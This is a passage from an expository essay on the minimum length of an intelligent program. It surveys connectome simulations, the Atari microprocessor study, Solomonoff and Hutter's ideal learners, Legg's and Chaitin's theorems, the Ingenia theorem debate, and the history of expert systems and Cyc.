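where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When another neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or drops by the same amount for each inhibitory one. The neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, and then starts again from zero. With these values, a resting neuron fires if roughly 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at once. The researchers took all the values from earlier work except the 0.275, which they chose themselves.

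The researchers first switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and in every run of the simulation the signal reached a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, the signal reached that neuron in only one run out of 100, so the pattern of connections matters a great deal.

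The team then tested the model against living flies by switching on chosen neurons with light. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of those 11 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the cell types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding these 106 cell types, the figure was 84%.

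The model made a surprising prediction about a group of taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt. Earlier work suggested that these neurons attract the fly to the salt. The model predicted that they would instead keep the fly from extending its proboscis toward sugar, but not if the sugar was concentrated enough. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The model also identified the known neurons in a separate circuit that controls how a fly cleans its antennae.

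The model by Shiu and colleagues leaves out the shapes of the neurons, the differences between receptors, the direct electrical connections between cells, and the fly's internal state, such as hunger. It also leaves out neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. Some of its errors show that it was too simple. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so neurons that inhibit others often have no activity to suppress. The model also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea in feeding. When the researchers blocked, only in Usnea, a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was switched off altogether.

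The model's neurons are very simple, but its full description is long. Naming the two neurons at each synapse takes 34 bits, so the full list of connections takes up about 210 megabytes, while the equations take only a few lines. The experiment shows that a simulation can drop much of the detail inside neurons, but not that the list of connections can be shortened.

Other work has started to do that for the fly's eye, where the same small circuit repeats hundreds of times. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network with this repeating wiring and left 734 numbers unknown, including the strengths of the connections between cell types. They trained the network to detect motion in videos, without showing it any recordings of fly neurons. Its simulated neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, so the researchers could work out many of the missing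 details from the wiring and the task.

Simulations of the mouse are less complete. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. Researchers in the project also trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice. The network did not simulate any biological wiring, but it could predict how the neurons of other mice would respond to new films. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used a supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million realistically shaped neurons. They did not test whether the simulation could do what a mouse does.

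### The worm that nobody can fully simulate

Nobody has a simulation that accounts for everything the worm *C. elegans* does, although it has only 302 neurons and should be easier to simulate than a fly. Its wiring has been known since 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published it. One of the best simulations so far, which a Beijing group published in 2024, includes 136 of the neurons and the worm's body. The simulated worm wriggles towards food much as a real one does, but a real worm also lays eggs, mates, sleeps, and learns which smells to avoid.

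The worm's wiring diagram shows where synapses are but not how strong they are, and it doesn't always show whether they excite or inhibit. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's laboratory activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others in the head responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The wiring diagram alone predicted the results poorly, partly because some signals travelled by neuropeptides rather than through synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite this work when they warn that their kind of model would handle some circuits badly.

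The fly model probably did better partly because its test was easier. It had to predict whether a signal would get from a taste neuron to a muscle, not what the whole animal would do next. Nobody has shown that it could reproduce a fly's behavior over a whole day.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the worm that its nervous system needs a long description. Suppose that each of its 7,000 or so synapses needs one byte for its strength, which takes 7 kilobytes. If there are 100 important neuropeptides, and each neuron either releases each one or doesn't, and either responds to it or doesn't, that adds

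302 × 100 × 2 = 60,400 bits,

or less than 8 kilobytes. The real list would be longer, because strengths change and neurons have internal properties of their own. But the main difficulty is measuring these values in a living animal a millimetre long.

### A microprocessor on the dissecting table

Even with perfect measurements, neuroscientists might not recognise a simple algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a chip that people already understand completely, the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced every connection, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three kinds of animal behaviour and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

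"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor from a simulated chip in turn, as a neuroscientist might destroy a small piece of brain, and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of a few hundred others stopped some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need at that point and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

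The other methods were similarly misleading. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though none of them was directly related to brightness. Different parts of the chip had their own rhythms, as parts of the brain do, but these were by-products of the computation. Software for finding cell types sorted the transistors in part of the chip into several types, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor.

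Jonas and Kording were mainly worried about whether neuroscience can explain how the brain works. Their study is also a good illustration of how measurements can exaggerate the length of an algorithm. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Yet each transistor has three terminals, and 12 bits are enough to say which wire each one connects to, so the chip's whole wiring takes up

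3,510 × 3 × 12 ≈ 126,000 bits,

or 16 kilobytes. The cartridge for each game held another 4. A researcher who judged the system by its recordings would overestimate its complexity by a factor of about 75,000 after one second, and by more the longer the recording went on.

Programs that play old Atari games on a laptop usually reproduce the chip's function without simulating its transistors, by carrying out the processor's 56 instructions. Engineers use hundreds of numbers to describe a real transistor precisely, but the chip's designers made sure that each one would act as a switch.

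The best reason to be cautious about comparing brains to chips is that brains had no designer, so a circuit that evolved could depend on quirks of its cells that an engineer would have kept from affecting the function. Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising from chips to brains, and they say that the chip has more in common with a worm's nervous system than with a mouse's brain. Beniaguev suggests that evolution might favour clean divisions anyway, because parts that don't depend on one another's details can improve separately. The all-or-nothing spike, which lets very different neurons send signals to one another, may be an example. He describes this as intuition, though, and neuropeptides are one exception to the idea that only spikes and wiring matter.

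### Simulations that don't learn

The connections in Shiu's fly model never change, and the networks that copy pyramidal cells imitate cells whose synapses are fixed. These experiments therefore study what finished circuits do and leave out how the brain learns, which is what the dispute over a simple algorithm is mostly about.

Removing NMDA receptors made a neuron much easier to copy, but nobody has shown that a person's reasoning depends on the extra complexity the receptors add to a single cell. There is much better evidence that they matter for learning. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks these receptors, and the rats had trouble learning where a platform was hidden in a pool of cloudy water. The receptor is useful for learning because it can detect that a signal has arrived while the receiving neuron is already active. A program can detect this by multiplying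 two numbers, one for the signal and one for the receiving neuron's activity.

Other details might matter to learning in the same way. Synapses contain hundreds of kinds of protein, connections between neurons grow and disappear, and cells called glia, which don't fire, also affect how synapses change. Most of this could be ordinary cell maintenance, or some of it could be part of the learning rule. The decisive test would be to leave these details out of a simulated brain and see whether it still learned as well as an animal, but nobody can do that yet.

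Even if much of the biological detail matters, the rule might not be very long. A rule that followed 300 kinds of molecule, with an equation of 100 characters for each, would take up 30 kilobytes. It would be slow to run, because the program would have to solve all 300 equations at each of 100 trillion synapses.

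## What mathematics can prove about the shortest intelligent program

Experiments on simulated brains can't prove that every intelligent program must be longer than a certain length. Such a proof would need an argument about intelligence itself, like the counting argument for a directory of random telephone numbers. Several theorems about learning and prediction look as if they might provide one.

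### Ideal learners a few lines long

Some of the most powerful learning methods anyone has described are also among the shortest. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence of ones and zeros without knowing anything about where it comes from. His method considers every possible program and gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind a string x is

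M(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the method predicts whichever next symbol has more weight behind it. (The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.)

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. A program that alternates forever might be 20 bits long, and one that alternates for eight digits and then prints only ones might be 35. The first program is 15 bits shorter, so it gets 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight, and Solomonoff's method gives a high probability that the next digit is 0.

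The method also learns quickly. Suppose that the shortest program for the whole sequence has K bits. Whenever the method guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong guess or behind no guess at all, and that weight disappears. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) is left. But the right program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−K), so

2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−m), and therefore m ≤ K.

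If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however strange the pattern is.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. At every step, his ideal agent, AIXI, considers each plan of action, uses Solomonoff's weights to predict the observations and reward that would follow, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its definition fits in a few lines of mathematics.

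Nobody can run either method, though. Adding up the weights requires knowing whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps will print something later, and Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, calls this the critical flaw in Solomonoff's theory.

### Short programs that take too long

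There are computable methods in the same spirit. In 1973 Leonid Levin published one for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computer's time, and checks whatever they produce. A simple version takes steps from the programs in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, so that program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth and program 3 every eighth. If a program of l bits finds the answer in t steps, including the check, Levin search finds it in at most

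2^l × t steps.

The code for this search is short, and for any problem of this kind the search is as fast as the best program, apart from the factor 2^l, which can be enormous. If the best program is 100 bits long, about the length of a twelve-letter word, the factor is 1.3 × 10³⁰. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, the search would take 40,000 years to do the work of one step of the best program. For a program of a thousand lines, or 320,000 bits, the factor has about 96,000 digits.

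Hutter found a way to avoid this factor for any problem with a precise specification. His program divides its time between three jobs. It spends 10% going through all possible proofs, looking for one that some program p meets the specification and never takes longer than a certain time bound. It spends another 10% calculating those time bounds for the input x, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest bound so far. The total time is at most

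5 × t(x) + d × (the time it takes to calculate t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is the time bound of any program that the search could find in this way, and c and d don't depend on x. For very large inputs, the search is therefore only about five times slower than the best program with a proof.

The search time is now in the constant c, which grows with the number of proofs the search has to go through. If the right proof is 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters), c is more than 10³⁰² steps. Hutter calls the constants tremendous.

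He also proved that, in a limited sense, a program can be both short and fast. If p is the shortest program that provably meets the specification, adding his search to p gives a program that is only slightly longer and still meets the time bound above. Longer programs can save only a fixed number of steps. But those steps can take longer than the age of the universe, so the short program can be too slow to use.

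Hutter says his method does not help with poorly specified problems. Intelligence is one of them, since nobody has written a formal specification of learning a trade or holding a conversation. Any such specification would be part of the program and count towards its length.

AIXI doesn't need a specification of each task, only a reward. Hutter also described a computable version that outperforms any other agent with a size of at most l and a thinking time of at most t, but its own thinking time is about t × 2^l. Its code hardly gets longer as l increases, because it contains l only as a number. So if time didn't matter, a program of a few pages might be able to match any agent that could ever exist, however complicated. A theorem showing that an intelligent program must be many megabytes long would therefore have to take running time into account.

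### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that a computable predictor can't be both short and nearly as general as Solomonoff's. His theorem is the closest thing there is to a proof that intelligence must be complex.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that takes the first symbols of a sequence of ones and zeros and always guesses the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The predictor can have unlimited time, memory and data.

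Take any predictor p, and build a sequence that always does the opposite of what p predicts:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

For example, suppose p guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The opposite sequence starts with 1, so p guesses 1 next, and the second symbol is 0. Then p guesses 0, and the third symbol is 1. The sequence continues as 101010…, which is easy to predict, but p gets every symbol wrong.

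The opposite sequence can't be much more complex than the predictor, since a program can generate it by running p and flipping each answer. If ω is the sequence, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the small, fixed length of the instructions for flipping.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. It can't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n. But the sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c. It follows that

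K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a million bits of complexity must therefore be about a million bits long. Letting the predictor guess at random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than chance.

Legg also proved that a predictor needn't be much longer than this. To learn every sequence that has a program of n bits or less, Legg's predictor runs all such programs and follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. Some of the programs get stuck, and nobody can tell in general whether a silent program is stuck or just slow, so the predictor also contains a number h, which is how many of the programs never stop producing symbols. To predict symbol k + 1, it runs them all until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols, then stops waiting for the rest.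 Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and the predictor can follow one that matches.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or less, so h takes about n + 1 bits to write down, plus a little to mark where it ends. The whole predictor has a length of at most

n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c′,

where c′ is again fixed. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits plus the constant, so Legg's lower bound is almost as high as it could be.

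Legg concluded that very powerful prediction algorithms must be complex. He extended this to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

### Which sequences need a long predictor

The proof is correct, but no person meets the standard it sets. If a computer could simulate your brain exactly, it could work out each of your guesses in advance and show you the opposite symbol. Every guess would be wrong, but you would be no less intelligent. Since people don't learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, a human-level program doesn't have to either.

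Legg's own paper shows how much difference this makes. It describes a predictor of fixed length that can learn any sequence generated by a program that, for all large enough n, outputs the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It finds the first program on its list whose output matches the symbols seen so far, and predicts the next symbol that program outputs. Once n is large enough, the list includes the right program.

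So the only sequences that require a long predictor are ones that are almost impossible to compute. For infinitely many values of n, producing the first n symbols of such a sequence takes at least 2ⁿ steps. A supercomputer running since the Big Bang would not yet have taken 2¹²⁰ steps. No human has ever had to predict anything like this. Legg mentions that 2ⁿ could be replaced by a much faster-growing function, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, without changing the result.

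He adds that his lower bound still holds if "complexity" counts running time as well as length. But a predictor can then count as complex just because it is slow, as with the fixed-length predictor, which has short code but an absurdly long running time. To get a minimum length from this version of the bound, one would also have to limit the running time and then show that people can predict all the sequences in question.

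The complexity of a sequence is also a poor guide to how long its predictor must be. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever. That sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but its predictor is almost as simple as a program can be.

A more useful predictor looks for repetition. If somebody repeatedly recited a telephone directory of 23 million random bits, a short program could store it during the first recital and predict all the later ones. Legg proposed measuring a sequence by the length of the shortest predictor that can learn it, which is the relevant measure for how long a learner must be. For the endlessly repeated directory, that length is close to zero.

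### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to support the view that intelligence requires a lot of built-in knowledge. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems of a certain kind.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of five. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three. If all eight are equally likely, each unseen label is 1 in half of them, whatever the first five were. So a learner that has found a pattern in the five labels gets 50% of the rest right on average, the same as one that guesses by tossing a coin.

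A learner can therefore beat chance only if some patterns are more likely than others and it tends to expect those patterns. The theorem doesn't establish how many bits it takes to write down such an inductive bias.

A learner might need very few built-in assumptions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data can usually be shortened a great deal, so a general preference for simple patterns may be enough to learn a wide range of subjects.

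They give a formula for how much simplicity helps. If a learner settles on a rule that takes K bits to write down, and the rule fits n randomly chosen examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the last term is about 6 percentage points for a rule of 1,000 bits and about 19 for a rule of 10,000 bits. The formula gives a guarantee for short rules, but it doesn't prove that long rules fail.

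Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner's built-in assumptions could suit data it was not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. They then trained a convolutional network, which is designed to recognise photographs, to classify these pictures. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's assumptions about images were useless or harmful. It still classified new rows well, and using the formula, the researchers could explain most of its success by how compactly they could describe the trained network.

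Even if a learner needs a different bias for each subject, it could contain many biases and use the data to choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues imagine picking the best of 100 million learning algorithms by testing them all on 20,000 examples. Naming one of the 100 million takes only 27 bits, and the winner's error on new cases would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. A short program can generate all 100 million algorithms. One near state-of-the-art design for recognising images fits in 280 characters of code, though that code relies on a large library of standard routines.

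None of this proves that a short bias is enough for everything people can do. People learn some things from very few examples, and a preference for simple patterns may not be enough for that. But if they have some extra bias, we can't work out its length from the no free lunch theorems. Goldblum and colleagues go further and say the theorems should play no part in discussions of how much bias to build into a model.

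### Why nobody could recognise the shortest program

Even if somebody found the shortest intelligent program, they almost certainly couldn't prove it was the shortest, because of a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s.

Chaitin's theorem concerns formal systems, in which a computer can check every proof step by step. For any such system that is consistent and can express the relevant statements, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L. Nearly all long strings do have a complexity greater than L, and the system can prove this general statement.

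The argument uses a program that goes through all the proofs in the system one by one until it finds a proof that some string x has a complexity greater than L, and then prints x. Suppose the axioms and the instructions for searching take 5,000 bits, and L is 10,000, which takes another 14 bits to write down. If the search succeeds, a program of about 5,014 bits has printed a string that, according to the proof, no program of 10,000 bits or less can print. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds and no such proof exists.

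Proving that a 10,001-bit program is the shortest one for its output would mean proving that the output has a complexity greater than 10,000, which the system can't do. The same argument works for programs that take inputs, as an intelligent program would, except that the search finds the program with the supposedly minimal length and runs it instead of printing a string. Hutter notes that no algorithm can even produce successive estimates that are sure to eventually reach the length of the shortest program for a given function.

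Legg used Chaitin's method to prove a similar limit for predictors. Above some value of n, no formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. Such predictors exist, and he explained how to build one, but his method requires the number h, and nobody could prove that they had the right value.

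Chaitin's theorem does not rule out a proof that a program is the shortest if that program is shorter than L. A proof would also be possible in principle if intelligence meant passing a particular test within a particular number of steps, because a computer could try every shorter program and confirm that they all failed. But the search would be impractical, since the number of programs of up to 10,000 bits is about 2^10,000, which has over 3,000 digits.

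Upper bounds don't have this problem. Anyone who writes a shorter program that works has proved that the old one wasn't the shortest.

### Adding twenty numbers

Time and storage also limit how *long* a workable program can be. The computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrated this with a thought experiment about addition in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man who understands no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. Levesque asked what such a book would have to be like.

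In Levesque's version, the messages are lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person in the room has to reply with their sum without knowing how to add. One possible book simply lists the answers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, and each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. That makes

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

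Levesque generously puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, and each atom would still have to store 10¹⁰⁰ answers. Leaving most of the answers out doesn't help. A book with 10²⁰ answers, about the largest anyone could build in 2009, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a random list.

Another book does the same task in a few pages. It has a table with the sums of all pairs of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and four short procedures for adding a digit to a three-digit number, adding up a column of twenty digits, and carrying what is left over to the next column. Levesque compares it to a pamphlet and says that anyone who memorised it would really know how to add.

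There are books in between. The reader could treat each pair of digits as a single digit in base 100, which requires a larger table but half as many columns. The size of the table and the number of columns vary as follows.

| How the book treats the numbers | Sums in its table | Columns to add |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 4 | 34 |
| Ordinary digits | 100 | 10 |
| Pairs of digits (base 100) | 10,000 | 5 |
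| Whole ten-digit numbers (base 10¹⁰) | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| One look-up for the entire list | 10²⁰⁰ | – |

A longer program can save time, but further savings soon require a much longer program. Replacing a table for ordinary digits with one for whole numbers cuts the work about tenfold but makes the table a billion billion times larger. Levin search is at the opposite extreme, with very little code but an impossible amount of work. Programs short enough to store and fast enough to run lie somewhere in between.

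Conversation has far more possible cases than addition. If a speaker has just ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of a thousand words. No brain or computer can store a reply to each of them, so it must work out its replies from something much more compact. Levesque's argument is a good reason to think that an intelligent program can be vastly shorter than a list of everything it might do. How much shorter depends on how regular human behaviour is, and addition is unusually regular. A book that gave twenty random digits for each list of numbers would have as many entries as one that gave their sum, but no pamphlet could replace it.

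### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) presented a proof that nobody can build human-like intelligence by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They call it the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia.

Dr. Ingenia has many advantages over real engineers. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without any errors in the data, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit k, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s, her program A must satisfy

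Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where n measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but not exponentially fast. For instance, if people might do any of 10 things in a situation out of 1,000 possible ones, chance is 1%, and she only has to do a little better than that. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

Van Rooij and colleagues connect this to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given example inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and promised that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

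If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving it the examples, testing the resulting program on new ones, and repeating this several times. If the best program did better than a coin flip, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, one almost certainly doesn't. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, a fast method for her problem would also be a fast method for an NP-hard one. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her problem is intractable, and that any AI that people build in the near future will be a "decoy" that behaves very differently from a human being.

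Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The examples start out as human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on any examples a computer can generate efficiently. Dr. Ingenia's method might be excellent at learning what people do but useless at Perfect-vs-Chance. Then she couldn't use it to solve the harder problem, and there would be no contradiction.

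Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to other tasks. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The same reasoning would then prove that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network did this well in 2012. It would also prove that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

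Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn everything, which was already well known. Some learning problems are hard by design, such as predicting the output of a strong cipher without the key. But human behaviour is full of regularities. A chess player's moves, for example, at least follow the rules of chess. A learner with a suitable inductive bias might pick up such regularities quickly.

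One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people can't hold much in their heads. They do long calculations with pen and paper, and learning the method is much easier if the examples include what they write down. He says he hasn't proved the opposite either. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn, but a proof would need a mathematical description of it, which nobody has.

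Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem. This is hard to accept, because a language model selects each piece of text from tens of thousands of options and still correctly predicts how a person would continue a sentence far more often than it would by chance. The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no single success could refute it, but the successes so far don't look like what it was supposed to predict.

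Even a correct version of the theorem wouldn't establish how long an intelligent program must be. Dr. Ingenia's problem is to find a program, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable one exists. That program could be short even if it is hard to find.

### What a useful lower bound would take

No known theorem gives a useful lower bound on the length of a program with human-level ability. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) found a similar lack of proof for claims about the limits of language models. He sorted the best-known arguments by whether they claim that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, beyond what the networks can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. Many were about learning. Even the arguments he could state precisely were far from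 proven, usually because nobody understands human thinking well enough to describe it mathematically.

Proving a lower bound on length would involve the same difficulty, since the proof has to start from a precise statement of what the program must do. It would then have to show that the task requires many bits that the program can't get from experience. This is easy to show for the telephone directory, provided that the program can't see the directory first. It is much harder to think of human abilities that require such bits. People do have some arbitrary instincts, such as a liking for sugar, but a program could be just as capable without them, and people learn most of the other arbitrary things they know.

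The remaining possibility is that a short program could do everything a person can, but too slowly to be useful, and that only a long program could do it quickly. This may well be true, given how much computation Levin's and Hutter's methods need. Proving it would require ruling out every shortcut a short program might use. Computer scientists find this very hard, even for problems they can define exactly. The Ingenia theorem, for example, depends on the claim that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which nobody has proved.

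## What the history of AI shows

Nobody can yet prove how long an intelligent program must be, but each program that works sets an upper bound on the length needed for its abilities. AI researchers have had two main ideas about what an intelligent program would look like. Some thought that intelligence is mostly a large body of specific knowledge, which people would have to write down. Others hoped that a short learning program could acquire that knowledge, given enough data and computing power.

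### Knowledge written by hand

In the 1970s and 1980s, the most successful hand-written programs were expert systems, which were collections of if-then rules that engineers compiled by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to choose antibiotics for severe infections, had about 600 rules. When outside experts graded treatment plans without knowing who had written them, MYCIN scored 65%, and five Stanford medical faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

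Such programs failed outside their own subjects. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to point out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. He thought such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he set out to write it down in a system called Cyc. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million common-sense rules, all entered by hand. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc contained facts such as that Isaac Newton is no longer alive, that an apple falls if you let go of it, and that nobody can throw an apple into space.

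In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), his team had spent about 2,000 person-years on it by 2017 and had written some 24 million rules and assertions. So he was right about the labour, but the number of rules and assertions was almost a hundred times his minimum for rules.

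If each of Cyc's 24 million rules takes 50 characters, together they take up 1.2 gigabytes. That is more than the human genome can hold, and almost ten times the billion binary digits that Turing thought would be enough for the imitation game. Turing proposed educating a child machine to avoid programming everything by hand, which he thought would take sixty people fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and still couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

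The AI researcher Ken Forbus, quoted in Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Cyc with showing that logical rules can capture a significant part of common sense. But Cyc never came close to general intelligence. This may be because intelligence needs many more than 24 million rules. It may also be because a list that keeps growing is just a poor way to describe something shorter, as with von Neumann's catalogue of triangles.

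### Sutton's bitter lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), published the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that, across seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had eventually beaten methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. In chess, programs that tried to encode human strategy lost to Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on recordings beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Researchers found the lesson bitter because building in their own knowledge always helped at first.

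Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concluded that programmers should stop trying to write them down and instead build methods that can find them. In other words, he expected a short learning algorithm that would learn a great deal of content.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that AI still depends on human ingenuity, which now goes into designing each network and collecting its data. Networks that recognise photographs work well partly because engineers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that built-in knowledge matters more where data are scarce. Deep Blue is an awkward example for Sutton because its designers worked with grandmasters to tune its formula for judging positions, which had about 8,000 features.

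These criticisms show that successful learners contain some human design, but not that they contain a lot. The lesson is limited as evidence about length for a different reason, which is that general methods won as computers became millions of times faster. Their success shows what a short program can do with an enormous amount of computing. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, recalled in 2024 that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because progress depended on better ideas. He said he knew exactly how he would use one after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

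### What AI took from brains

The most successful learning algorithms borrowed some ideas from biology. Artificial neurons descend from McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons. Convolution applies the same small detectors all over an image. The idea goes back to 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan in 1980, and Yann LeCun trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. A detector that covers three pixels by three has nine weights, which the network reuses at every position. If it learned a separate detector for each position in an image of 200 by 200 pixels, it would need 360,000 weights.

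Reinforcement learning came from psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from rewards, and neuroscientists later used it to study the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error signal in one of Richard Sutton's algorithms, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse.

AI left out most of the brain's biological detail. Today's neural networks have no spikes, no dendrites, no neuropeptides and nothing like the thousands of cell types in a mouse's brain. They learn by backpropagation, which calculates exactly how much each connection contributed to an error, and nobody has found a brain that does this the same way. Attention, the central operation in the Transformer, shares its name with a psychological process, but engineers developed it in 2014 for machine translation.

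Each of the ideas AI borrowed from the brain takes only a few lines of code. This is good evidence that the abilities AI already has don't require the brain's other details. But researchers took the ideas that were easiest to use, and something they left out might explain why people learn from much less data than AI does.

### The parts of a language model

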